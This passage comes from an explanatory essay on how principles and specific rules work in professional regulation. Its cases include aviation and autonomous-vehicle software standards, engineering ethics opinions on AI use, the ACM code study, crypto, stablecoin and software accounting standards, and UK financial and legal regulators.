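It is hard to know how typical the Nimrod safety case was. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases across industries and cite research that found little evidence of how well they work as a regulatory tool. Industries that use safety cases are often dangerous and already closely supervised, so their accident records don't isolate the effect of the safety case.

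### Software for aircraft and driverless vehicles

Unlike boilers and walls, software can contain a fault that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. US rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one per billion flight hours. A single test aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so testing alone can't show that software meets this goal.

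The aviation industry's main software standard, DO-178C (2011), regulates how developers write software. The FAA accepts it as one way to meet the legal requirement. Developers first assess how much harm a failure could do. Software that could cause a crash has to meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only a minor effect has to meet 26. The objectives cover planning, written requirements, reviews and testing.

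One objective for the most critical software concerns decisions that depend on several conditions. Suppose a program reverses the engines' thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The developer needs at least three tests. In the first, both conditions are true, and the program reverses the thrust. In the other two, a different condition is false in each, and the program doesn't reverse the thrust. Together, the tests show that each condition can change the result by itself.

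This process is good at checking that a program meets its written requirements, but it helps less if the requirements are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that largely followed its specification could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The method is also poorly suited to machine learning. A driverless car may recognise pedestrians with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples. Nobody writes a requirement for each number, and processing a single test image may run nearly all of the code. A developer could meet a target for testing every line and still know little about whether the car will recognise a person in a wheelchair at dusk.

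UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety company UL published in 2020, therefore requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It doesn't specify a particular sensor or set a pass mark for a road test, but it contains long lists of things the safety case must consider. It also requires independent assessment and continued monitoring once the vehicles are in use. The lists make it harder to leave out an awkward hazard, as the Nimrod team did, though a company could still answer each item superficially. DO-178C is easier to audit because a reviewer can check whether a test or review took place, whereas a reviewer using UL 4600 has to judge whether the argument is good.

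### AI in engineers' ethics opinions

Individual engineers also have professional duties, whichever technical standard applies to their work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States has a fairly general code of ethics, and its Board of Ethical Review publishes advisory opinions on how the code applies to particular cases.

A recent NSPE opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report on groundwater pollution and prepare design drawings. The engineer checked the report carefully but only skimmed the drawings, which had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board did not object to the use of AI itself, but it faulted the engineer for entering the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission, leaving technical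 citations out of the report, and putting a professional seal on drawings without adequate oversight.

The last point rests on a duty called "responsible charge", which requires an engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, not just review finished drawings. This duty is stricter than the American Bar Association's advice that lawyers check AI output before filing it. The board compared AI to an intern. The engineer should set the limits of the problem, question the proposed solution and understand it before accepting it.

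The opinion is less clear about whether engineers must tell clients that they used AI, and an engineer could quote it in support of either answer. Its discussion says that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the code. Its conclusion, however, says that the engineer had no duty to disclose unless the contract required it, but should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

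The board has applied the same general duties to new software for decades. In 1990, it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they had directed the work, and it predicted that AI would come next. A 1996 case, described in NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, shows how a broad duty can help when a technical standard is out of date. An engineer's tests showed that software for facilities such as nuclear plants was safe under existing standards, but the engineer knew that stricter standards were about to appear and that the software might fail them. More testing would be expensive and take at least six months. The board decided that the engineer still had to recommend the testing and explain why it was needed, and leave the business considerations to the company.

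General duties were much less helpful for driverless cars. The board considered a car that must choose between injuring its passengers and hitting a pedestrian, and concluded that the car should minimise harm so as to affect the fewest people. A programmer would still have to decide how to weigh a likely broken leg for one passenger against a small risk of death for two pedestrians. NSPE has since proposed outcome-based standards for judging when autonomous vehicles are ready for public roads, according to the Michigan Society of Professional Engineers' *NSPE releases policy on Autonomous Vehicles*.

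### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Software developers usually don't need a licence, so a voluntary code of ethics may be the only professional guidance they have. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does with 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

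Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. For each of 11 dilemmas, everyone then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Many of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online.

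The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%). In a dilemma about taking company data home, the proportions were 10% and 11%.

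The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a single question, and correcting for 11 questions raises that threshold. The largest gap among professionals was 21 points, on a question about intellectual property, but students showed almost no gap on the same question. The study also measured what people said they would do soon after seeing the code. A developer who has discussed the code with colleagues for years, or who could lose a job for breaking it, might respond differently.

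The control group had also read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed set of principles with a very general appeal to ethics. The result suggests that adding more principles to a broad appeal does little by itself. It doesn't show how people would behave with no ethical guidance, or with a specific ban on software that detects tests.

Earlier research on codes of ethics in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their own study on one of those two, a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard.

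Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. Of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, none had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This gives some support to teaching a principle through examples of what happened when people ignored it, but it doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

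## How long does guidance take to catch up, and do principles stay general?

The engineers' ethics board could apply its general duties to AI without changing the code, but many technologies eventually need new text. There are three delays: the time from a technology's wide use to the first official advice about it, the time from wide use to a binding text, and the time from a text's publication to its first substantial revision.

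| Technology and profession | Wide use | First guidance | First binding text | First revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers (engineers) | By 1880 | 1888 (at least 8 years) | 1908, Massachusetts (at least 28 years) | 1918, to the 1915 national code (3 years) |
| Email (lawyers) | About 1995 | 1999 (4 years) | None specific to email | 2017 (18 years) |
| Online prescribing (doctors) | About 1998 | 2002 (4 years) | 2008, federal law (10 years) | 2014 for the guidance (12 years); 2026 for the federal regime (18 years) |
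| Crypto-assets (accountants) | About 2017 | 2019, international (2 years) | 2023, United States (6 years) | Under way since 2025 |
| Generative AI (lawyers) | November 2022 | July 2024 (20 months) | May 2026, Florida (3½ years) | None yet to the ABA's opinion |

The starting dates are judgements, and choosing different ones can greatly change the measured delay. The first accounting guidance on cryptocurrencies came ten years after the first of them, Bitcoin, began running in January 2009. The table counts from 2017, when a price boom made cryptocurrencies widely known. But few listed companies held much bitcoin until the software company MicroStrategy began buying it in August 2020, and counted from that date, the guidance was 14 months early.

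The measured delay also depends on which texts are counted. The table mostly uses national texts, but smaller bodies were sometimes quicker. Florida's state bar issued advice on generative AI six months before the ABA did, and by mid-2023 a few judges had issued orders on its use that bound lawyers in their own courtrooms.

Wherever the table has both advice and binding text, the advice came first, as expected, since a committee can explain an existing duty without waiting for a legislature. The last column shows that the federal in-person rule for prescribing, one of the most specific texts in the table, went 18 years without a lasting replacement. Specific rules should need revision sooner than principles, and this one did need it much earlier, but Congress and the DEA both had to act. The accounting board that wrote the American crypto rule could reopen it with a single vote, and did so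 within two years. Five cases are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that when a text is revised depends as much on who controls it as on how badly it fits the technology.

### Bitcoin as an intangible asset

American accounting standards originally classed bitcoin as an intangible asset by default, because nobody had designed a treatment for it. The standards define intangible assets as assets that lack physical substance and are not financial assets, a class that includes trademarks and broadcasting licences. Bitcoin has no physical substance, and it isn't a financial asset because nobody owes the holder anything.

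Under the rules for intangible assets with no fixed life, a company recorded its crypto holding at cost and wrote it down if the value fell. Journal of Accountancy's *New crypto accounting rules may spur early adoption* explains that the company could never write the holding back up, even if the price recovered completely. According to Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Improvements to the Accounting for and Disclosure of Certain Crypto* (2023), the company had to use the lowest observable value during the reporting period, so a brief crash counted even if it had reversed by the end of the period.

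Suppose that a company buys bitcoin for $10 million in January. The holding drops to $6 million for a day in February, recovers to $9 million by the end of March and reaches $14 million by December. The company sells it at that price the following January. The table compares the old treatment with fair value, the treatment that replaced it, under which the company reports the current market price (all figures in $ million):

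| Date | Market value | Old book value | Old effect on profit | New book value | New effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| End of March | 9 | 6 | −4 | 9 | −1 |
| End of December | 14 | 6 | 0 | 14 | +5 |
| Sale in January | 14 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |

Both treatments produce a total profit of $4 million, but the old one reports a $4 million loss in the first year and an $8 million gain in the second. Under the old treatment, the balance sheet at the end of December shows $6 million for an asset that any reader could price at $14 million. That treatment also gave managers some control over reported profit, because they could time the $8 million gain by choosing when to sell.

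In Diver's terms, the old text was still clear but no longer fitted the assets it covered.

### How two boards responded

The international board acted first, without writing a new standard. In November 2018, it decided not to add cryptocurrencies to its work plan and instead asked its interpretations committee to consider publishing a decision on how existing standards applied to them, according to IAS Plus' *Holdings of cryptocurrencies*.

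In *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019), the IFRS Interpretations Committee used elimination to decide how companies should account for cryptocurrencies. It considered only those that have no issuer and give the holder no contract with anyone. They did not count as cash, because the committee knew of none used so widely to price goods that a company could base its whole accounts on it. They were also not shares in another business and gave no contractual right to receive anything, so they were not financial assets. That left the standards for inventory and intangible assets. A company that sells cryptocurrency in the ordinary course of business treats it as inventory, and any other holder treats it as an intangible asset.

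The international rules for intangible assets were less harsh than the American ones. They let companies reverse earlier write-downs and revalue an intangible asset that trades in an active market, although gains above cost are mostly left out of reported profit.

The American board, the FASB, added the subject to its agenda in May 2022 after receiving hundreds of requests for guidance on digital assets, according to Accounting Today's *FASB releases exposure draft for cryptocurrency standards*. It published a draft in March 2023 and the final standard that December. Companies had to report qualifying crypto-assets at fair value, with gains and losses included in profit, for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2024, but could adopt the standard earlier.

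The board took only 19 months to issue the standard after adding the project to its agenda. Counting from 2017, most of the six-year lag came before the board started work, so starting earlier would have saved much more time than drafting faster.

### The edges of the crypto standard

The 2023 standard applies only to assets that meet six criteria. The asset must be an intangible asset, exist on a blockchain or similar shared ledger, be secured by cryptography, and be fungible, meaning its units are interchangeable. It must not give the holder a claim on other goods, services or assets, and the company reporting it must not have created it.

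Non-fungible tokens, which are unique and may represent a digital picture, for example, fail the fungibility test. There is a practical reason to exclude them, because it is hard to find a market price for something unique. Excluding wrapped tokens is harder to justify. A wrapped bitcoin lets people use bitcoin's value on another blockchain, and its holder can exchange it for an ordinary bitcoin. This right is a claim on another asset, so the token fails the criteria even though its price normally follows bitcoin's.

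If the company in the example had held wrapped bitcoin and applied the ordinary rules for intangible assets, it would still have shown $6 million in December, while a competitor with bitcoin itself showed $14 million. NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, reports complaints that the narrow scope has created a "two-class system".

The standard also doesn't say how to measure a crypto-asset on the day a company acquires it, or when a company that lends or wraps its tokens should take them off its books. According to FASB's *Digital Assets* (2026), slides for a joint meeting with the international board, companies have decided when to remove tokens by using the rules on revenue, the rules on transfers of financial assets, advice from their auditors and regulators, and a practice aid from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

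In November 2025, the board voted 7–0 to take up these transfers and consider widening the standard, CFO Dive reported. The standard had been compulsory for less than a year. By September 2026, the board had told its staff to draft an amendment, which would be open for comment for 60 days. KPMG's *FASB makes progress on crypto asset transfers project* (2026) explains that the amendment would extend the standard to tokens that give a right to another asset it already covers, including wrapped tokens. A company that lends out crypto-assets would keep them on its balance sheet, adjusted for the risk that the borrower won't return them.

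This would create another unclear boundary, because the board has not decided what counts as lending. A direct loan to another company probably would count. KPMG thinks it is unclear whether depositing tokens with an automated lending program would also count, though the economic result may be similar.

The narrow scope may have been reasonable, because it fixed the largest problem quickly. If the board had waited to settle the treatment of every kind of token, companies might have kept recording bitcoin at its lowest price for several more years. But the six criteria are close to yes-or-no tests, and they needed attention about as soon as theory predicts for a specific rule in a fast-changing field.

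### Stablecoins and an old definition

The FASB chose a different approach for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Companies wanted to know whether they could report stablecoins as "cash equivalents", the short-term investments that appear alongside cash in their accounts. A cash equivalent must be readily convertible to a known amount of cash and so close to maturity that changes in interest rates hardly affect its value. American standard-setters wrote this definition in the 1980s for assets such as Treasury bills, and stablecoins have no maturity date.

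The FASB's slides show that companies had classed stablecoins as cash equivalents, intangible assets, financial assets or derivatives. A company with $5 million in the bank and $25 million in stablecoins could therefore report either $30 million or $5 million of cash and cash equivalents.

The board considered rewriting the definition or adding a new term, "digital cash equivalent". In the proposal it published on 18 August 2026, it kept the definition and added three examples instead. According to Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Enhancements to Disclosures About Cash Equivalents* (2026), the board thought that examples would be quicker and less likely to have unintended consequences for other assets. The examples all involve a company with 100 stablecoins:

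- In the first, the company has a contract that lets it redeem each coin directly from the issuer for $1 on demand, without significant fees. The issuer holds at least $1 in cash or short-term Treasury bills for every coin, in a separate account. The coins qualify.
- In the second, the company has no right to redeem from the issuer but expects to sell the coins on an active market for about $1 each. They don't qualify.
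- In the third, the company can redeem directly, but the issuer backs the coins with gold and other crypto-assets. They don't qualify either, because the value of the backing could fall.

The proposal doesn't define "stablecoin", which is sensible because it's hard to tell a product's terms from the name. Accounting Today's *FASB proposes stablecoin disclosures* quotes the board's chair, Richard Jones, comparing stablecoins to private credit, which nobody can usefully discuss without knowing the terms of the deal. A test based on redemption rights and reserves could still apply if people called the product something else.

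Under the second example, an exchange could still report a coin as a cash equivalent when a customer holding an identical coin could not, because many issuers redeem coins directly only for a few exchanges and trading firms. The board's reason for this distinction is that each intermediary adds a risk of not being paid. Companies whose coins qualify could also choose not to report them as cash equivalents, so the examples would reduce the differences in reporting between companies but not remove them.

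The proposal doesn't specify how large a "significant" fee is or what legal arrangements make a reserve account separate. It explains "on demand" as redemption within normal processing time and "without undue delay", which is also open to interpretation. Companies will probably ask about all three. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, will also generally forbid companies to treat coins from unapproved issuers as cash equivalents once it takes effect, no later than 18 January 2027.

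*FASB invites opinion on cash equivalents and digital asset draft rules* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board invited comments on the proposal until 19 November 2026. The proposal won't bind anyone unless the board adopts a final version, and it plans to set the effective date after considering the comments.

### Software that no longer came in stages

The FASB's 2025 change to software accounting removed detail. When a company builds software for its own use, it has to decide which costs to expense immediately and which to capitalise, meaning record as an asset and spread over later years. American guidance from 1998 divided a project into three stages for this purpose. A company expensed its costs while choosing what to build, capitalised most of the costs of designing, coding and testing, and expensed costs again once the software was in use.

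The old guidance suited projects in which a team planned the whole product, then built it, then handed it over. From the early 2000s, many developers switched to "agile" methods, in which a team plans, codes, tests and releases a small piece of software every few weeks. If a team costs $100,000 for each two-week cycle and spends 20% of its time on planning, 60% on coding and testing, and 20% on maintenance, the company would capitalise about $60,000 under the old guidance, for the coding and testing. But someone would first have to sort the two weeks' work into stages that the team no longer used.

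In September 2025, the FASB dropped the stages. A company now starts to capitalise costs when its management has authorised and committed to fund the project, and it is probable that the company will finish the software and use it as intended. If the software has novel or unproven features, or the company keeps making major changes to what the software should do, it must wait until it has resolved that uncertainty. Training and maintenance remain expenses.

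The change becomes mandatory for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, almost 30 years after the original guidance, though companies can adopt it earlier. The stages stayed in the guidance for so long partly because accountants could work around them with timesheets and estimates, which cost money but never caused an obvious scandal.

The new test should fit future development methods better because it doesn't depend on the order in which people work, but it is harder to check. An auditor can look for a document that marks the end of the planning stage, but judging whether completion is "probable" means relying on a forecast by managers who may want to report higher profits. In the survey by Nelson and colleagues, auditors often let such judgements pass because they couldn't prove them wrong.

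### Who answers the questions

Each profession has bodies that interpret existing texts between revisions, and they have different powers.

In American accounting, the Emerging Issues Task Force has met since 1984 to settle narrow questions before companies' practices diverge. Its members come mostly from audit firms and companies, and its answers become binding once the FASB approves them. A separate Derivatives Implementation Group answered questions about the long and detailed standard on derivatives. Kabureck (2016), then a member of the International Accounting Standards Board, recalled that the group produced several hundred pages of "hair-splitting rules". Detailed standards therefore need interpretation too, as principles do.

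The international committee that ruled on cryptocurrencies cannot change a standard, and it describes its decisions as explanations of existing text. In practice, its decisions rule out other accounting treatments. EY's *IFRS Developments* (2019) told companies that they could no longer account for cryptocurrencies as financial instruments, or develop their own policy under the general standard for matters that no other standard covers.

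A lawyer or engineer can depart from an advisory ethics opinion, but this may be hard to defend before a disciplinary board. Ethics committees answer questions about particular facts, and a later committee can replace an opinion without asking a court or legislature to amend the underlying duty.

ASME's Code Cases add options instead of interpreting existing text. Suppose a manufacturer wants to build a pressure vessel from a new alloy. It sends test data to ASME, whose committee may allow the alloy up to a certain temperature and stress. Other manufacturers can then use the alloy under the same conditions, if the authorities where they work accept the case. ASME may later move the permission into the code itself. Because manufacturers can go on using the older alloys, a Code Case can add certainty without taking away much flexibility, whereas an accounting interpretation normally picks one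 reading and rules out the others.

### How a principle hardens

A principle begins to harden into a specific rule when a question comes up that its general wording doesn't clearly settle. An official body answers the question for one set of facts, and people in similar situations copy the answer because that is easier and safer than working out their own. Auditors and regulators then expect them to follow it. Eventually, people compare their situation with the published example instead of considering the principle's purpose.

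The stablecoin proposal shows this happening without any change to the definition. A company can now argue that a coin is "readily convertible" to cash because it trades constantly at almost exactly $1. If the board adopts the second example, that argument will fail for any company without a direct right to redeem, however deep and reliable the market is. The three attributes in the examples could easily become a checklist, although the board says that companies should weigh them together and that its examples of reserves are not exhaustive. Canadian accountants treated lease thresholds as strict cutoffs even though the text said "usually".

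Unofficial advice can also turn into rules. The AICPA's practice aid on digital assets is not binding, but companies rely on it, and the AICPA keeps adding to it. In August 2026, it added material on companies that issue stablecoins and on auditing revenue from cryptocurrency mining (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Updates Digital Assets Practice Aid*). One option for the FASB's project on crypto transfers was to write lending scenarios from AICPA guidance into the binding standard (BPM, *FASB Addresses Gaps in Crypto Asset Accounting*).

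Principles don't always turn into specific rules. The ABA's advice on email went from general approval to case-by-case assessment, and the engineers' ethics board still applies broad duties to each new kind of software. Accounting principles probably turn into rules faster because auditors check how every listed company has applied them before the accounts are published, and both companies and auditors want a rule they can cite. Nobody routinely checks how a lawyer decides to send a file, so lawyers have less need for a uniform answer.

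Certainty can save a good deal of money. Suppose that 1,000 companies hold stablecoins and each spends $10,000 a year on its own analysis. If published examples reduce that to $2,000, the companies together save $8 million a year. In the break-even condition, the examples lower the cost of each decision under the principle, and they cost much less than a new standard.

Kabureck thought that supporters of detailed rules exaggerated the value of uniform answers. In his view, accounts are comparable if they are close enough for investors to draw conclusions, and reasonable differences of judgement rarely change a decision to buy or lend. This may be true of small differences in an estimate, but it is much less convincing for the company that could report either $30 million or $5 million of cash and equivalents, since a lender would want to know which figure to believe.

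His objection that detailed answers go out of date is stronger. Interpreters also have to work with the categories in the existing text, a limit he doesn't discuss. The 2019 committee could decide which old standard applied to bitcoin, but it couldn't create a better one. Its decision ended a disagreement and stopped companies from using the standard on financial instruments, which might have let them report bitcoin at market value, with changes in value counted in profit. Four years later, the American board made that treatment compulsory.

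## Can principles work without a strong supervisor?

A published interpretation of a principle helps a firm only if the body that judges compliance shares it. In the 2000s, British financial firms had to show that they sold customers suitable products, and some proposed to prove it with customer satisfaction surveys. Their regulator, the Financial Services Authority, replied that people can be happy with an unsuitable product if they don't understand it. Black (2010) recounts this dispute in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* and argues that the meaning of a principle depends on whether a regulator, a court or an ombudsman has the final say.

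If that body knows little about a firm or is reluctant to act, the firm in practice decides for itself what a principle means. Specific rules also need enforcement, but their meaning doesn't depend on it. When no police are on the road, drivers can decide for themselves what counts as a "reasonable" speed, but a limit of 30 miles per hour stays the same.

### The FSA's principles

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks, insurers and brokers in the United Kingdom until 2013. Its 11 Principles for Businesses were short and general. One required firms to maintain adequate financial resources, and another required them to treat customers fairly. The FSA also had several thousand pages of more detailed rules, some of which European law required.

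In April 2007, the FSA published a paper about relying more on principles and judging firms by outcomes, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable products, went out of date quickly and encouraged attention to the letter of the rules. Compliance Week reported that the FSA planned to reassess 80% of its rules by the end of 2008.

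The FSA knew this would demand more of its staff. The National Audit Office (2007), which examines public spending, called staff the "crucial ingredient" and noted a plan to invest an extra £50 million over three years, partly in training. But the FSA also cut the number of supervisors by 5% over two years to pay for better ones, according to the Birmingham Post's *FSA admits failings*.

### What the Northern Rock review found

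Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that had grown quickly by borrowing on financial markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits. A bank that lends for 25 years and borrows for a few months has to keep finding new lenders. In August 2007 those markets froze, and in September Northern Rock needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. Customers queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

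The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held only eight of their regular monitoring meetings with the bank in that period, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were held by phone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the part of 2007 that the review covered. Until February 2007, the teams supervising Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurers.

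About 18 months before Northern Rock collapsed, an FSA panel extended the time between the bank's major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Supervisors didn't have to give such panels developed financial analysis, so members could easily miss how much more the bank depended on markets than its competitors did.

The FSA concluded that it had applied its system badly, not that the system was wrong. Its board reaffirmed its support for principles and said that better supervision might not have changed the outcome, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The claim about supervision was convenient for the FSA but is hard to refute. A supervisor who saw the danger in 2005 would have had to make a profitable bank grow more slowly or pay more to borrow, when few people expected the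 markets to freeze.

Detailed rules did not reveal the problem either. In June 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) let Northern Rock calculate its capital requirement under the new international Basel II rules. This lowered the requirement, and the bank announced a higher dividend the following month. In *The Turner Review*, published by the FSA in March 2009, its chairman, Adair Turner, admitted that Basel II had absorbed many skilled staff while supervisors paid too little attention to whether banks could keep funding themselves.

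### Was the wording or the supervision at fault?

Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in a speech on 12 March 2009, "A principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles," according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009). The remark does not fit Northern Rock well, because its managers' main failing was to misjudge a risk. Sants thought people had misunderstood the phrase "principles-based" and preferred "outcomes-focused". The 11 broadly worded principles stayed in force, but supervisors would now challenge managers' decisions as well as check their procedures.

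*In defence of principles* (2009), by the accountancy body ICAEW, replies to critics by distinguishing principles from light supervision. It argues that principles need skilled supervisors who challenge managers, and notes that American banks did no better under more detailed rules.

The FSA's conduct supports this reply. Its "Treating Customers Fairly" programme relied almost entirely on one principle, but Black found it very demanding. Firms had to show that they met six outcomes at every stage, from product design to dealing with customers after the sale, and had to send people posing as customers to test their sales staff. The FSA applied similar texts much more gently to the big banks' wholesale business, which London was competing with New York to attract.

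An international comparison complicates the argument. The Financial Services Authority found that the United States and Spain supervised banks more intensively and relied more on rules than Canada and the United Kingdom did. One American agency alone had more than 30 staff working on site at a bank the size of Citibank. Yet the American and British systems both failed, while Canada and Spain had avoided the worst at the time of the comparison. Spain's banks then needed a European rescue in 2012, so Canada, which had relatively few supervisors, was the clearest success.

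The review suggested that Canada had benefited from a limit on banks' borrowing relative to their capital, and from a requirement to insure any mortgage with a deposit below 20%. Both are bright-line rules, and Canada's experience suggests that a few well-chosen numbers can partly make up for limited supervision, though four countries are too few to settle the question. Unlike a breach of a principle, a breach of a numerical limit can show up in banks' routine returns, where even an inattentive supervisor may notice it.

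### Solicitors and the cost of working it out

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, adopted a similar approach after the crisis. On 6 October 2011, it replaced a more prescriptive system with "outcomes-focused regulation", according to its *Attitudes to regulation and compliance in legal services* (2012). The new code set outcomes for firms to achieve and gave examples of behaviour that might show they had done so. Even so, the SRA's handbook at one point ran to 648 pages, Passmore writes in *Regulatory reform*.

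A year later, the SRA surveyed 1,000 firms. Only 51% agreed that the system made clear what outcomes it expected, although more than 80% of respondents were compliance officers, according to Legal Futures' *SRA survey*. Two-thirds said compliance took more time than before, and 55% had not used the new flexibility, according to Solicitors Journal's *Two thirds of firms say OFR takes more time*.

The burden was heavier for small firms. Firms with five to ten partners spent an average of £22,360 on administration, while sole practitioners spent more than £12,000 in all. If these figures cover similar costs, the larger firms paid about £2,200 to £4,500 per partner. Firms also expected their compliance officers to spend about a day a week on regulation. That is a fifth of a sole practitioner's working time, but only 2% of the combined working time in a firm with ten lawyers.

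Some large firms had a dedicated contact at the SRA whom they could ask questions. In a poll of 59 of these firms, about a fifth thought compliance cost too much and took too much time, according to Legal Futures' *SRA builds relations with high-impact firms*. Among the 1,000 firms in the general survey, 34% complained about the cost and 44% about the time. Large firms can spare the money and time more easily, so the contact may explain only part of the difference.

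The Regulatory Policy Institute thought small firms would be better off with simple rules. Without them, each firm has to guess how the SRA will view its conduct, and thousands of firms repeat the same work, according to Legal Futures' *Two years into OFR and now LSB research asks*. This applies Kaplow's argument about frequent questions to firms that can't afford much advice.

In November 2019, the SRA made its code shorter and more general, dropping the lists of outcomes and example behaviours. DAC Beachcroft's *The SRA Standards and Regulations 2019* (2020) warned that this might leave more room for errors of judgement. The early results were better than in 2012. After a year, 37% of solicitors said the change had reduced the burden of compliance and 20% said it had increased it. After three years, 72% said they understood the rules, and complaints to the SRA had not risen significantly,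 according to the SRA's *Standards and Regulations* (2024), which summarises an evaluation the regulator commissioned. Some solicitors still feared that the SRA would interpret the text differently from them.

The evaluation measured opinions better than conduct, and complaints are a weak measure of compliance because clients often can't recognise bad legal work. In October 2023, while the researchers were finishing their study, the SRA shut down the law firm Axiom Ince after more than £60 million of clients' money went missing. An independent review for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA, later found that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. The duty to protect clients' money is one of the clearest that solicitors have, so weak supervision can undermine specific rules as well as principles.

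### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over consumer protection from the FSA in 2013, has applied a broader principle since July 2023. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Since July 2024, the duty has also covered products no longer on sale. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. Further rules cover product design, price and value, clear communication and customer support. Customers can complain to an ombudsman but can't sue a firm for breaching the duty.

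One early test concerned "GAP" insurance, which covers the difference between a written-off car's current value and what the owner paid or still owes. According to FCA data, only 6% of premiums was paid to customers in claims, and some firms paid up to 70% of the premium in commission to sellers. In early 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market paused sales at the FCA's request. Some resumed a few months later with better terms.

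This correction was quick, and the FCA did not have to write a rule on commission first. But insurers already had a duty to offer fair value, and the FCA could act partly because it had collected figures on claims. The case is stronger evidence that good information helps than that the new wording does. To isolate the new duty's effect, researchers would have to compare prices and customer losses for products it covers with those for similar products it doesn't cover, before and after 2023.

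### The fairness objection

A supervisor strong enough to make principles work can also use them unfairly. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act, but under a broad principle they may not know until the regulator decides they broke it. Black calls the danger of guessing wrong "interpretive risk". The FSA's first leaders promised not to punish firms for breaching a principle alone, but by 2007–08, 44% of its enforcement actions relied solely on principles, up from 30% a year earlier.

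The largest dispute of this kind concerned payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. Banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed. When the FSA told firms to reconsider past sales, the banks' trade association went to court, arguing among other things that the FSA could not use its principles to demand more than its specific sales rules did. The High Court rejected this in April 2011, and firms eventually paid customers about £38 billion. The banks could say that the FSA had changed its requirements after the sales were made, though their customers could reply that a bank doesn't need a detailed rule to know it shouldn't sell people insurance they can't use.

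Discretion also makes it easier for a supervisor to treat firms unequally or give way to pressure. Turner told a parliamentary committee that politicians used to ask the FSA, "Why are you being so heavy and intrusive?" Industries lobby over rules too, but leniency under a principle may leave no public record, unlike an exemption written into a rule.

Regulators can reduce these problems by publishing reasons for their decisions, following their own precedents and letting firms appeal. In 2005, for example, a tribunal criticised the FSA's investigation of the insurer Legal & General and reduced its £1.1 million fine. Regulators can also announce a new interpretation of a principle and punish only later breaches, or be lenient with firms that made an honest mistake.

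Safe harbours offer more certainty. In an informal version of one, the FSA would "confirm" guidance written by trade associations. It promised that following this guidance would help protect a firm from punishment, and that a firm would not be in breach merely for doing something else. Because the industry was drafting its own protection, the FSA still had to be able to spot guidance that was too lenient. Precedents and safe harbours answer much of the objection, but each one also makes the principle more like a set of rules.

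### Do detailed standards protect companies from lawsuits?

Shareholders can enforce principles as well as regulators can. In the United States, they can sue a company for misleading accounts. A detailed standard might give them a clear breach to point to, or it might help the company argue that it misunderstood complicated rules and made an innocent mistake. That argument matters because securities fraud generally requires intent or recklessness.

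Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012) studied American class actions from 1996 to 2005 that alleged accounting violations. According to Lim and Cheng (2016), in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, shareholders were more likely to cite areas of accounting governed by principles, perhaps partly because of the innocent-mistake defence. This suggests that detailed standards give companies some protection against lawsuits, but it doesn't show that companies behaved better under them. Some areas governed by principles, such as revenue, may attract lawsuits because errors there affect share prices most.

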